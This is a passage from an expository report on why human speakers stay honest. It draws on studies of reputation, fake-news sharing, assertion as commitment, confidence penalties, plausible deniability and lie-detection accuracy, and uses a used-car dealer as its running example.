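A liar can lose partners as well as an audience. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar argue in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* that people evolved among many possible partners for hunting, trading and other joint work, and competed to be chosen by the best ones. Skill alone doesn't make someone a good partner. Among the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Western Australia, the hunters others most often chose to hunt with were those who shared the most meat, not those who were most skilled.

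Heintz and colleagues use "strategic vigilance" to mean the abilities people use to predict whether a partner will cooperate. They use "honesty" more broadly than this report does, to mean any choice to give up a benefit because it is due to someone else under a rule. This includes telling the truth when a lie would benefit the speaker.

Heintz and colleagues think that when people choose partners, they consider what each has delivered but also try to work out what each intended, because past results are a poor guide once circumstances change. An employee who reports every mistake while the manager is in the room may stop when the manager leaves. People also give credit for effort. In experiments by Andrew Delton and Theresa Robertson, participants imagined people foraging for food. They thought better of someone who made a large sacrifice to provide a little than of someone who provided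 a lot with hardly any sacrifice.

If people judge intentions in this way, a lie about one thing can make them distrust the liar in other matters too. The neighbour may buy her car elsewhere and also keep the dealer off the committee that looks after the street's repair fund.

### What a false story costs its source

Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, measured how much trust a source loses by passing on a falsehood. In their first experiment, 1,040 Americans read three or four news stories from a single source. The source was either an invented outlet, such as "MBI news", or an acquaintance called Charlie or Skyler. The stories were all real, all fake, or all of one kind except the last, which was of the other kind. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it in future.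 A second experiment, with 1,532 participants, used political stories.

| Stories | Trust lost by one fake story after three real ones | Trust gained by one real story after three fake ones |
|---|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Favouring the reader's party | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Favouring the other party | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Sources lost trust faster than they could regain it, so one real story can't make up for one fake one. Only sources whose stories were all real had ratings similar to those of mainstream media.

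However, the experimenters didn't tell participants which stories were fake until the end, so participants had to go by how plausible each story seemed. A separate group had already rated the fake ones as less accurate. The experiments therefore measured a penalty for stories that sound false, which a source could also face for reporting a surprising truth. They also don't show whether people punish a liar more than someone who shared a false story by mistake.

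Altay and colleagues then asked whether people anticipate the penalty. They showed 469 social media users 12 fake stories and asked how much they would have to be paid for their contacts to see each one, with options of nothing, $10, $100, and $1,000 or more. Some participants imagined the story coming from their own account and others from an anonymous one. On average, about two-thirds of participants wanted payment for a given story, even when it favoured their own party. Those who imagined it coming from their own account wanted more.

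A final experiment with 142 people used stories about COVID-19. On average, 71% wanted payment to share a fake story and 56.5% to share a real one. People asked for more money to share fake stories from their own account, but using their own account made no reliable difference for real ones, as we would expect if they were protecting their reputation. But since more than half wanted payment even for real news, much of their reluctance must have had other causes. The question was also hypothetical, and Altay and colleagues call for studies of what people actually share.

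Caring about reputation could also make people less careful. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) models senders who learn from likes and negative comments how good their own sources are. In the model, people with unreliable sources learn to stop sharing, but fake news spreads more when senders care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy. Someone who wants to seem well informed, for instance, may pass on a story before checking it.

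### Gossip and official records

People can avoid a dishonest dealer they have never met if others have warned them about him. Scott-Phillips expects reputation to deter lying much more strongly once people can tell each other who is honest, and thinks this may be why so much conversation is gossip. In 2007, Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues tested the effect of gossip with a game in which students could give each other money and write short comments about how others had played. Players were more generous to those with good comments, and the comments influenced them even when they could also see the person's actual record.

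That last result is worrying because gossip is also easy to fake. A rival dealer can say that the gearboxes slip whether or not they do. In a second study, in 2008, Sommerfeld's team found that players who saw several comments about the same person were better at directing their generosity towards people who had been generous. A false rumour does less harm when most of the other reports are accurate. Gossips also have reputations to lose, but this only helps if listeners remember who told them.

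Some institutions keep more careful records. Sperber and colleagues expect vigilant people to develop social ways of checking information as well as mental ones, and courts, professions and science provide examples. In American federal courts, lawyers can call someone to testify that a witness has a reputation for lying, and can usually bring up a recent conviction for a crime of dishonesty such as perjury or fraud. Since 1990 a national database has recorded disciplinary actions against American doctors and malpractice payments made on their behalf. Hospitals must consult it before letting a doctor practise, so a doctor can't escape a bad record by moving to another state.

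*The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Susan Feng Lu, Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues, measured what happened to scientists' earlier papers after a journal retracted one of their articles. Each earlier paper lost an average of 6.9% of its citations a year compared with similar papers by other people. There was no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves. They had still published something false, so other researchers seem to be judging more than accuracy, much as Heintz and colleagues would predict.

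### Why some liars keep their audience

Sperber thought in 2001 that the reputational explanation explained less than it seems to. He accepted that speakers often gain more in the long run by protecting their credibility than by lying, but he saw several exceptions.

Some lies are more credible than some truths, and reputation can't deter a plausible lie that nobody will ever expose. Suppose an honest dealer is selling a car that really did belong to an elderly woman who drove it only to church. Buyers have heard that story before, so he might seem more honest if he made up a duller owner, and the lie wouldn't damage his credibility unless someone looked up the car's history. Reputation does give honest speakers some help with implausible truths, because listeners will believe more surprising things from someone with a long record of being right. The dealer can also show buyers the paperwork.

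Audiences also reward loyalty. Sperber gives the example of powerful people, who may care about loyalty as much as credibility, so flattering them can benefit the speaker even when it misleads them. In the experiments on fake news, sources lost just as much trust when the fake stories favoured the reader's own party, which suggests that loyalty offers limited protection. But those readers had no ties to "MBI news", and they might be more forgiving of a friend or a party leader. Altay and colleagues suspect that a few strong partisans gain more standing with their own side by sharing false stories than they lose by being inaccurate.

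Sperber's most serious objection is that listeners often lose too much by ignoring someone who has lied to them. A car buyer can go to another dealer, but only your sister can tell you how she feels about her job, and she may be the only person who knows what your mother said at lunch. If you ignored her because she once lied about a broken vase, you would miss a lot of true information. Sperber concludes that an occasional lie is unlikely to destroy listeners' trust, even if they discover it.

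This undermines Scott-Phillips's claim that listeners lose nothing by shunning a liar, which is true only when they have someone else to turn to. It also weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example of the deterrence condition, a lie that gained the speaker 3 wasn't worth telling because it carried a 50% chance of losing 9, an expected loss of 4.5. If listeners disbelieve a known liar on only a third of later occasions, the loss falls to 3 and the expected loss to 1.5, so the lie becomes worth telling.

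Sperber goes too far when he says that a lie in one situation is no evidence that the speaker would lie in another. Someone who deceives a friend for $20 has shown that a small gain is enough to make them lie. People can also punish a liar without ignoring what the liar says. If your sister has lied to you, for example, you can refuse to go into business with her and still listen to her news.

### Poor memory, strangers and new names

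Listeners often forget who told them something, and the evidence that they remember cheats especially well is mixed. Scott-Phillips cites several studies in which people recalled cheats' faces better than cooperators' faces, and others with conflicting results. Pat Barclay, for example, found in 2008 that people best remembered whichever type was rarer. This bias would still help listeners where liars are rare. Listeners also don't need to remember the lie, because a lasting bad impression of the liar is enough to make them avoid that person.

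One-off encounters are harder to explain. Scott-Phillips accepts the prediction by Lachmann and colleagues that people will need costly signals when they meet only once or can't verify what they hear. But two people who never meet again may still share acquaintances, or use a website that records how each has behaved. Paul Resnick and colleagues tested the value of such a record in an eBay experiment published in 2006. A well-established seller of vintage postcards sold matched lots under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more under the established name, although one or two bad reviews didn't detectably change what they paid under the new names.

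This also makes changing names a less attractive way to escape a bad reputation. If car buyers behaved like the postcard collectors, a dealer who reopened under a new name would get about $480 less for a $6,000 car than a dealer with an established good name. He would keep getting less until he had rebuilt a good record. But this works only if buyers are wary of newcomers, which also penalizes the honest ones.

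### When nobody can find out

Reputation seems unable to explain why many people told the truth in the die-roll experiments even when they were completely anonymous. Heintz and colleagues suggest that people judge their own behaviour as a wary partner would. Nobody can track what every possible partner thinks of them, so people monitor their self-image instead, and they dislike seeing themselves as untrustworthy. In *Moral reputation*, Sperber and Baumard (2012) similarly suggest that people may have evolved to behave morally because it earns them a reputation as good partners.

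A speaker who decides case by case whether a lie is safe will sometimes misjudge the risk. Suppose again that a lie gains 3 and exposure loses 9. A speaker who sees a 10% chance of exposure expects a net gain of 2.1, and so tells the lie. If the chance is really 10%, someone who refuses to lie gives up that 2.1. If it is really 50%, the liar loses 1.5 on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if more than 58% of the lies that look this safe really carry the 50% risk. If gossip doubles the loss from exposure to 18, the figure drops to about 17%, so a dislike of lying is much more useful to people whose neighbours gossip.

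Heintz and colleagues add that a real dislike of lying makes someone a more convincing partner. If others are good enough at telling real honesty from a calculated show of it, the best way to seem honest is to be honest. Their evidence includes experiments in which people who talked before playing a cooperation game predicted each other's choices better than chance. Beating chance doesn't require much accuracy, and people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. But partners who work together for years have much more evidence to judge by than a short conversation provides.

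The theory also fits how people lie in private. They cheat more when they could pass the lie off as a mistake or when it benefits someone else, and an observer would find it hard to call either kind of lie selfish. A rival explanation is that people absorb their community's rule against lying. Heintz and colleagues object that anyone who decided to break such a rule should then lie as much as possible, whereas most people cheat only a little. This objection isn't decisive, because people who accept the rule may think a big lie breaks it more badly than a small one. Heintz and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and leave open whether it does better than theories in which groups with cooperative norms outcompete other groups.

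## What does making an assertion commit a speaker to?

How much trust a car dealer loses over a bad gearbox depends partly on what he said about it. He will find it harder to defend himself if he said "The gearbox is sound" than if he said "I think it's sound, though I haven't had it apart." Some philosophers think that taking responsibility for the truth of a claim in this way is what makes an utterance an assertion.

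### Answering for a claim

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to swearing to it before a notary. Someone who signs an affidavit accepts legal penalties if it is false, and Peirce thought ordinary assertion was the same kind of act with milder penalties. He said people largely ignore polite formulas such as "I am perfectly delighted to see you" because nobody is punished for saying them falsely.

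Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, holds that a speaker who asserts something entitles listeners to repeat it and draw conclusions from it, and in return owes them reasons if they challenge it. Someone remains responsible for defending the claim, however many people repeat it. If the car buyer tells her brother that the gearbox is sound and he asks how she knows, she can refer him to the dealer, who then has to give a reason, such as a service record, or take the claim back.

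In 2019, Bart Geurts extended this idea to communication in general. He thinks people talk mainly to share commitments, which let them coordinate what they do. By making his assertion, the dealer commits to this buyer that he will act as if the gearbox is sound. If he then advised her to set aside $2,000 for a new one, she could fairly ask him to explain himself.

### Private beliefs and public words

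The main alternative view is that a speaker who asserts something is expressing a belief or trying to produce one in the listener. Paul Grice gave the best-known version. As Sperber and colleagues summarise it, a speaker who means something intends to affect the audience by getting them to recognise that intention. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, calls such views intentionalism and contrasts them with Geurts's.

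If assertion expresses belief, the dealer who lies has misrepresented what he thinks, whereas if it creates a commitment, he has taken on a responsibility he knows he can't meet. An honest mistake shows the difference more clearly. A mechanic who sincerely but wrongly says the brakes are fine has expressed his belief accurately, yet the customer can still hold him responsible. And if he privately changes his mind the next day, she can keep relying on what he told her until he takes it back.

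Young children may be a problem for Grice's view. Rakoczy and Behne (2019) point out in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?* that this view seems to require speakers to think about what others think about their own thoughts. Young children communicate before they appear able to do this.

The two views are partly compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Barney telling Betty, "I'll feed the cat." He has both expressed an intention and committed himself. But commitment better explains why speech is reliable, because listeners can remember what a speaker said but can't inspect the speaker's beliefs.

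### Inviting someone to trust

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman use a similar idea to explain why testimony gives listeners a reason to believe it. According to their assurance view, someone who tells you something gives you their word, which is different from giving you evidence. A photograph of metal shavings in the gearbox oil is evidence whether or not anyone meant you to see it. A mechanic who tells you the gearbox is failing also gives you his assurance, and Moran thinks this is a reason to believe him because he has freely taken responsibility for the claim. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust, which helps explain why people feel slighted when others don't believe them.

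Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper can learn just as much. A customer who overhears the mechanic from the next room has received no assurance, but has the same grounds for thinking that the gearbox is failing. This seems right about belief. The assurance matters more afterwards if the mechanic was wrong, because only the customer he spoke to has a complaint against him.

A speaker's assurance also can't be a good reason to believe them if they don't care about keeping it. To explain why people usually keep their assurances, we need to look at what they lose by breaking them.

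### Choosing how much to stake

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that speakers use confidence to signal how much they are willing to lose if they are wrong. This gives listeners a reason to believe confident claims. If sounding certain carried no extra risk, everyone would do it, and listeners would learn nothing from a speaker's confidence.

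Suppose a mechanic gains 9 on average from telling customers "I'm certain you need a new gearbox", and 6 from "I think you need one", because fewer customers act on the second. If the claim turns out to be wrong, he loses 15 for the confident version and 5 for the hedged one. Let *w* be the chance that he is wrong, and assume for now that customers always find out. Confidence is the better choice when

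9 − 15*w* > 6 − 5*w*, which means *w* < 0.3.

So he says he is certain only when he thinks he has at least a 70% chance of being right, and customers can infer this from his wording. If he knows the claim is false, he loses 6 by stating it confidently but still gains 1 by hedging. Stakes of this size would therefore lead liars to hedge rather than stop lying, but listeners also rely less on hedged claims.

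### When confident speakers are wrong

Vullioud and colleagues tested whether people lose more trust for being wrong when they spoke confidently than when they did not. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident person and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident one more.

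In two of the four experiments, participants followed advice either because the adviser sounded confident or because the adviser seemed competent. When the advice proved wrong, the confident adviser lost more trust. This suggests that people penalise speakers for the confidence that persuaded them as well as for the mistake.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had earlier found something similar with witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments in which an error hurt witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. In one about a car accident, as described in *The Psychologist*, people found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with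 the accident, but it showed that the confident witness's certainty was a poor guide to the truth.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found in a 2008 follow-up that witnesses' credibility depends on whether they had good reason to believe what they said. In *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), Pozzi and Mazzarella repeated the test online with 108 people. Two witnesses disagreed about who had caused a car accident, but both named the same man as a passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose account to believe, then did both again each time they learned something new.

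| What participants had learned | Confident witness's credibility | Hesitant witness's credibility | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the testimony | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both had named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The real passenger was his identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |

The twin excused most of the confident witness's error, though his credibility stayed slightly below where it had started.

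In a second experiment, with 109 people, both witnesses had named the right man, and 74% of participants believed the confident witness. Participants then learned that the passenger's back had been to the witnesses the whole time. Although the confident witness had been right, his credibility fell from 4.79 to 3.43, below the hesitant witness's 3.94.

These participants seem to have treated confidence as a claim to have good evidence, which fits Brandom's idea that speakers owe reasons. Pozzi and Mazzarella make a related point using Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness, in which a trustworthy person keeps their commitments and avoids making any they can't be sure of keeping. The hesitant witness lost no credibility when he turned out to be right, so people don't seem to penalise excessive caution. But hedging makes speakers less persuasive, which stops them from hedging everything.

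### One false claim in three wordings

In the earlier used-car game, half the cars are good and the buyer needs to be at least two-thirds sure that a car is good before buying it. Suppose a car is good if its gearbox is sound, and the buyer asks about a gearbox that the dealer knows slips. The dealer can state that the gearbox is sound, hedge the claim, or imply it by mentioning a trip he really made in the car.

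Dealers with bad gearboxes will be more reluctant to use wordings that expose them to more blame. Suppose dealers choose among three wordings. For every 100 dealers with sound gearboxes who use each one, 25 dealers with bad gearboxes use the wording that exposes them to the most blame, 50 use the next, and 60 use the one that exposes them to the least. A buyer who knows this would put the chance that the gearbox is sound at 80% after hearing the first wording, about 67% after the second, and about 63% after the third.

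| The dealer's answer | Chance that the gearbox is sound | Buyer's average gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
| "The gearbox is sound." | 80% | +$800 |
| "I think it's sound, but I'm not certain." | 67% | $0 |
| "I drove it to Chicago and back last week." | 63% | −$250 |

The plain lie is the only one that gives her a good reason to buy. It is also the hardest for him to defend when the gearbox fails. She can repeat his exact words to him and to her neighbours, and he can't reasonably claim that she misunderstood.

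If the dealer hedged, he can remind the buyer that he wasn't certain. That would be a good defence if he had been honest, but he knew about the fault, so "I think it's sound" was a lie about his own opinion. If she finds a repair quote with his name on it, the hedge no longer protects him.

If he mentioned Chicago, everything he said was true. But she had asked about the gearbox, so his answer made sense only as a way of telling her that the gearbox was fine. She may blame him as much as if he had said so. He can still insist that he was only talking about his trip, which makes it harder for her to convince others that he lied.

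The figures in the table depend on the buyer noticing that the dealer avoided a direct answer, and she may not. The linguist Anne Reboul has suggested that listeners accept implied claims more easily because they are less likely to examine them critically. If Reboul is right, the Chicago answer could convince the buyer as well as the plain lie would, while bringing the dealer less blame.

### Do people blame speakers for what they only imply?

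Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, tested whether implying something false damages a speaker's reputation less than stating it. In one story, you are a supervisor who needs a missing projector. Adam tells you that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. You later learn that someone had misplaced the projector and Louis had used a different one. Participants chose whether Adam or Joe should get a demeaning assignment, and which of them they would ask for advice about kindergartens.

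The researchers also tested presupposition, in which a speaker takes something for granted. For example, a speaker who says "It was Louis who removed the projector" takes for granted that someone removed it.

| Comparison | Participants | Trust question | Punishment question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or unconfident | 37 | 84% trusted the unconfident speaker | 73% punished the confident speaker |
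| Stated or implied | 41 | 73% trusted the speaker who implied it | No reliable difference |
| Stated or implied, repeated | 50 | 70% trusted the speaker who implied it | No reliable difference |
| Presupposed or implied | 39 | 77% trusted the speaker who implied it | No reliable difference |
| Stated or presupposed | 43 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Two further experiments, with 151 and 74 people, again found no overall difference between stating and presupposing. So a speaker can't avoid responsibility for a false claim by treating it as already known. Implying the claim does help the speaker, although the participants who preferred to trust the speaker who implied it weren't reliably less willing to punish him.

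This result calls for caution for two reasons. In the projector story, what Joe actually said was true, so participants may have given him credit for that. The researchers also excluded anyone who didn't agree, when asked at the end, that the speaker had meant the implied claim, which removed 130 of the 210 people who had read an implied version in the first experiment. Many of them may never have inferred the claim, or may have interpreted the speaker more charitably once they knew it was false. Including them made the advantage of implying larger.

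Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, argue that people are committed to what they mean, whether or not they put it into words. They tested this in three studies of broken promises, with 255, 294 and 310 participants. In one story, Jack needs €200 back from Ben by Monday to pay his rent. Ben promises to "definitely pay you back" in one version and to pay "before Monday" in another, but he pays on Thursday in both. Leaving out the date made no reliable difference to whether participants would rely on Ben again. Jack's need for the money by Monday did matter. When his rent wasn't due until Friday, participants judged Ben less harshly for breaking the same explicit promise.

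The other studies used promises that the speaker only implied. For example, a guest invited to a party where everyone has to bring food replies "Sure, I'll be there!" and then brings none. Across all six stories, participants were about as willing to rely on speakers who had implied a promise as on those who had made it explicitly. In five of the six, they were less willing to rely on a speaker when the listener had needed the promise kept. In three stories, though, they were more likely to agree that the speaker had failed to live up to a promise if it was explicit.

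These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Mazzarella and colleagues. A choice between two speakers can reveal a small preference that separate ratings miss, and promises may work differently from factual claims. Jack had also just told Ben exactly what he needed, which made the answer hard to misunderstand. Wording probably makes less difference when both people know what is at stake, as they do when a buyer asks about a gearbox.

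### Escaping blame

Plausible deniability is a speaker's ability to deny having meant something without sounding absurd. Steven Pinker has used it to explain why people offer bribes indirectly. If a driver asks a police officer whether they could "take care of it here", a corrupt officer can recognize the offer, but an honest one has little evidence for an arrest.

Some implications are harder to deny. Mazzarella and colleagues adapt an example from Grice in which Mary fears that her husband is having an affair. Her friend Susy tells her that she saw him at the cinema with a woman, though Susy knew the woman was his sister. Susy can later say she never meant to suggest an affair, but Mary is unlikely to believe her.

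A denial can work even when nobody believes it. In MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, the philosopher Sam Berstler observes that people get away with saying "That's not what I meant" when they are obviously lying. Reboul adds that a speaker who misleads with literal truths leaves the listener partly responsible for the false conclusion. Speakers can sometimes deny even what they asserted directly. Peet, in *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability*, notes that the meaning of many sentences depends on context, so speakers can claim that the audience misread the context. A dealer who said a car had been serviced "recently" can say he meant two years ago, which is recent for a car of that age.

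Experiments can't yet show how much blame people escape this way. Bonalumi and colleagues (2022) warn that existing studies, including their own, don't properly control for what listeners decide a speaker meant once they start thinking about arguments and reputations.

Deniable wording helps a liar less if it also makes listeners less likely to believe the claim. In the earlier example of the deterrence condition, a lie worth 3 to the speaker carried an expected loss of 4.5. If indirect wording halved the chance that the listener would hold him responsible, the expected loss would fall to 2.25, and he would gain by lying. But if the wording also made her less likely to believe him, so that the lie was worth only 2, he would again do better to tell the truth.

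Listeners can also ask a direct question. In the 1960s, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had held one for about six months, which was true, but didn't mention that he had once held one himself. In 1973 the US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, partly because the lawyer should have pressed him for a clear answer. The car buyer can likewise ask, "So is the gearbox sound?" The dealer then has to commit himself or openly avoid the question.

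### Confidence that nobody checks

The mechanic's potential losses deterred false confidence only because his customers always discovered his mistakes. If they discover only one in five, his expected loss from a false claim falls to 3 if he says he is certain and 1 if he hedges. He then does better to say he is certain even when he knows he is wrong (9 − 3 = 6, compared with 6 − 1 = 5). With these payoffs, his confidence stops being informative once the chance of discovery falls below 30%.

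In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) investigated why only some studies had found a penalty for overconfidence. In five experiments, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one and then learned how well each had performed. After learning that the confident person had performed poorly, participants viewed that person less favorably than the cautious one if the confidence had been put into words, but more favorably if it had been shown through manner, such as tone of voice or posture. The advantage for confident manner did not hold when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

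Tenney and colleagues think showing confidence through manner is safer for a speaker than stating it in words, because it is easier to deny. Listeners can't tell from a loud voice whether the speaker is 70% or 95% sure, and they can't easily quote it afterwards. A buyer can make a dealer's confidence easier to check by asking how sure he is and why.

It is harder to guard against speakers who have persuaded themselves. *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, by van der Weele and Schwardmann, describes an experiment in which people became more overconfident when they could profit from persuading others, and their confidence made them more persuasive. The penalty for being wrong doesn't deter such a speaker, because he doesn't expect to face it.

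Confidence is more useful to listeners when speakers have no reason to exaggerate. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) gave pairs of people a shared financial interest in identifying a target, but only one member of each pair received strong information about it. Their results in a face-identification task supported the idea that knowledge makes people confident and confidence makes them persuasive.

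### Is commitment just reputation?

The experiments suggest that the idea of commitment adds something to the sceptical explanation that the dealer tells the truth because he is afraid of losing customers. If people judged speakers only by how often they were right, the confident adviser and the competent one should have lost the same amount of trust for the same bad advice, and the witness who made a lucky guess shouldn't have lost any. People also keep track of how strongly a speaker committed to a claim and whether there was good reason to.

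The dealer's commitment also entitles the buyer to demand an explanation or her money back, even if nobody else ever hears about the gearbox. In American law, a seller's factual statement about a product can create a warranty even if the seller never uses the word "warranty", while general praise such as "it's a great car" usually doesn't.

Commitment alone can't deter lying. Saying "I guarantee it" takes no more effort than saying "I think so", and a dealer who is leaving town next week can say either. The buyer shouldn't rely on either statement unless someone will still be able to penalise the dealer if it proves false.

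## Are speakers honest because listeners are vigilant?

In 1764 Thomas Reid attributed the reliability of people's word to two matching tendencies, one to tell the truth (the principle of veracity) and one to believe others (the principle of credulity). He argued that if people learned to trust testimony from experience, their trust would grow with age, but it is strongest in young children and experience restrains it. The three-year-olds who kept believing a speaker they had been told was a liar fit this claim well. Reid also thought that telling the truth comes naturally, whereas lying takes effort.

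If Reid is right, listeners' checks are a minor safeguard against a few dishonest people. Sperber, by contrast, thinks most speakers are honest largely because listeners check what they say.

### Is it reasonable to believe people without checking?

David Hume argued in 1748 that people should believe testimony only because experience has taught them that it usually matches the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to other kinds of evidence. C. A. J. Coady objected that people have personally checked only a small fraction of what others have told them, which is too little to show that testimony is reliable. Coady and Tyler Burge are antireductionists, who think a listener may believe what she hears unless she has a reason not to.

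Elizabeth Fricker proposed a compromise called local reductionism. A listener has to watch each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence and believe him only if she finds none, but she doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker thinks that people already do this, mostly without noticing, and that anyone who didn't would be gullible.

Her rule is worth following only if monitoring speakers makes a listener's beliefs more reliable. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) concludes from research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers form beliefs no more reliable than those of people who trust blindly.

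### From poor lie detection to honest speakers

In *The Evolution of Testimony*, Michaelian turned this objection into a rival explanation of reliable speech. He and Sperber both start from the fact that people have gone on talking to each other, so listeners can't be falling for lies too often. Either listeners recognise and reject most lies, or speakers tell few. Michaelian argues that listeners recognise lies barely better than by guessing. He concludes that speakers must be mostly honest, and that something other than listeners' skill at spotting lies must keep them honest.

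He accepts that listeners look out for deception, but he thinks Sperber's evidence doesn't show that they detect it. When experimenters tell children that a puppet is mean, they test whether children use that information, not whether children could have worked out for themselves that a stranger was lying.

The survival of speech isn't enough to show that speakers are honest. A lost walker can benefit from following directions that are usually wrong, so people could have kept talking despite a lot of lying. The surveys in which most people report telling few lies are better evidence for Michaelian's view, though he grants that they aren't conclusive.

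### How well do people spot lies?

In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch videos of others telling the truth or lying, for example about their opinions or something they saw, and judge who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% normally expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

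If half the statements are lies, these figures mean the judges called 57% of all statements honest. Psychologists call this truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the evidence warrants. Levine reports that people in his own studies always judged more than half of the messages honest.

The results are poor partly because people look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Michaelian cites Aldert Vrij's review of 46 studies that tested this. Five found that liars looked away more than honest speakers, six found the reverse, and 35 found no relationship. Bond and DePaulo also found that people seem more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an honest dealer who badly needs a sale may seem dishonest.

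Practice doesn't seem to help much. Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, cites studies in which customs officials, police officers and federal law enforcement officers were also unreliable lie detectors. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies.

Levine suggests that judges do slightly better than chance because a few liars are transparent, giving themselves away to nearly everyone, while the rest are impossible to tell from honest speakers. Similarly, if students average 55 on a test of 100 true-or-false questions, they may each have learned a tenth of the material and guessed the rest, or the test may contain ten questions that anyone could answer and 90 that nobody could. The second explanation, which is like Levine's, is more likely if the students all score about the same. Bond and DePaulo's averages would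 fit Levine's explanation if 13% of lies were obvious to everyone and judges called 61% of all other statements honest, whether or not they were.

According to Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest and usually don't consider whether someone might be lying until something prompts them to. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) reports that people seldom assess a speaker's honesty spontaneously. Michaelian agrees, and thinks vigilance about honesty is mostly a deliberate process that starts when a speaker behaves oddly.

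Sperber and his colleagues think listeners check constantly and mostly without noticing, so a listener who reports no suspicion might still be checking. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (2021) gives this some support. It identifies a pattern in the sound of speech that quickly catches listeners' attention and makes a speaker seem unsure or dishonest, whatever the language. But an automatic check is useful only if liars actually sound like that. Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see them, but the overall average was only 54%.

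### What a weak filter is worth

Suppose that 90% of statements are honest, that honest speakers are always right, and that a listener judges as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's participants. Out of 1,000 statements, she believes 549 of the 900 true ones and 53 of the 100 lies. Of the 602 statements she believes, 91% are true, compared with 90% if she had believed everything.

To gain that one percentage point, she has rejected 351 true statements, more than seven for every lie she caught. She would often miss out on useful information.

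The next table applies the same 61% and 47% to other rates of honesty.

| Statements that are honest | Judgements that are correct | Believed statements that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.4% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 91.2% |

The middle column shows what Levine calls the veracity effect. Because people are better at recognising truths than lies, their accuracy rises when more of what they hear is true. Experiments usually use equal numbers of truths and lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the implications of this convention. Lies are much rarer in ordinary conversation, so listeners there could judge correctly more than 54% of the time just by believing what they hear.

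The right-hand column depends almost entirely on how honest speakers are. In the used-car game, once every dealer with a bad car says "good", half of the "good" claims are true. A buyer with this filter could raise that share to only 53.5%, and she needs two thirds to break even.

Michaelian (2012), in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, points out that listeners who were better at filtering out lies could make up for dishonest speakers. If listeners believed 95% of truths and only 5% of lies, 95% of what they believed would be true even if half of all statements were lies. So honesty isn't the only possible explanation of reliable speech, but people who judge by a speaker's manner don't filter nearly this well.

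### Is lying harder than telling the truth?

Michaelian thinks that three things discourage lying. Liars risk their reputation, they feel bad about breaking rules they have learned to accept, and lying takes mental effort. He gives most weight to the mental effort. A liar may have to invent a coherent story, hold back the truth when it comes to mind, and keep playing a part while watching how the listener reacts.

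Some evidence suggests that lying takes mental effort. Vrij's team found that lies become easier to detect when speakers have to do something mentally demanding, such as telling their story in reverse order. Michaelian also cites brain-imaging studies that found areas that are more active when people lie but none that are more active when they tell the truth.

This effort probably doesn't prevent many lies. The dealer has said "it runs perfectly" about dozens of good cars and can say it about a bad one without thinking. Bond and DePaulo describe a view on which some everyday lies are scripted and take less effort than scrupulously telling the truth. Saying "Your muffins are the best ever" is much easier than criticizing them honestly without hurting anyone's feelings. In the die-roll experiments, claiming a 6 takes no invention, yet many people who could have lied this way didn't.

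If lying takes more effort than honesty, people in a hurry should lie less. But in experiments that Shaul Shalvi and colleagues reported in 2012, people under time pressure lied more about a die roll. Two later attempts to repeat one of these experiments found no such effect, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side.

Some of the effort of lying also exists only because listeners might be suspicious. Michaelian says that liars monitor their own behaviour and their listeners' reactions because they are less likely than honest speakers to take their credibility for granted. Someone lying to a person who believed everything would not need to do either. Guilt about lying may have a similar origin, since people are unlikely to have learned to feel it in a community where nobody minded being lied to. Michaelian presents effort and guilt as an alternative to vigilance, but they seem to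 depend on it in part.

### Honest because someone may find out

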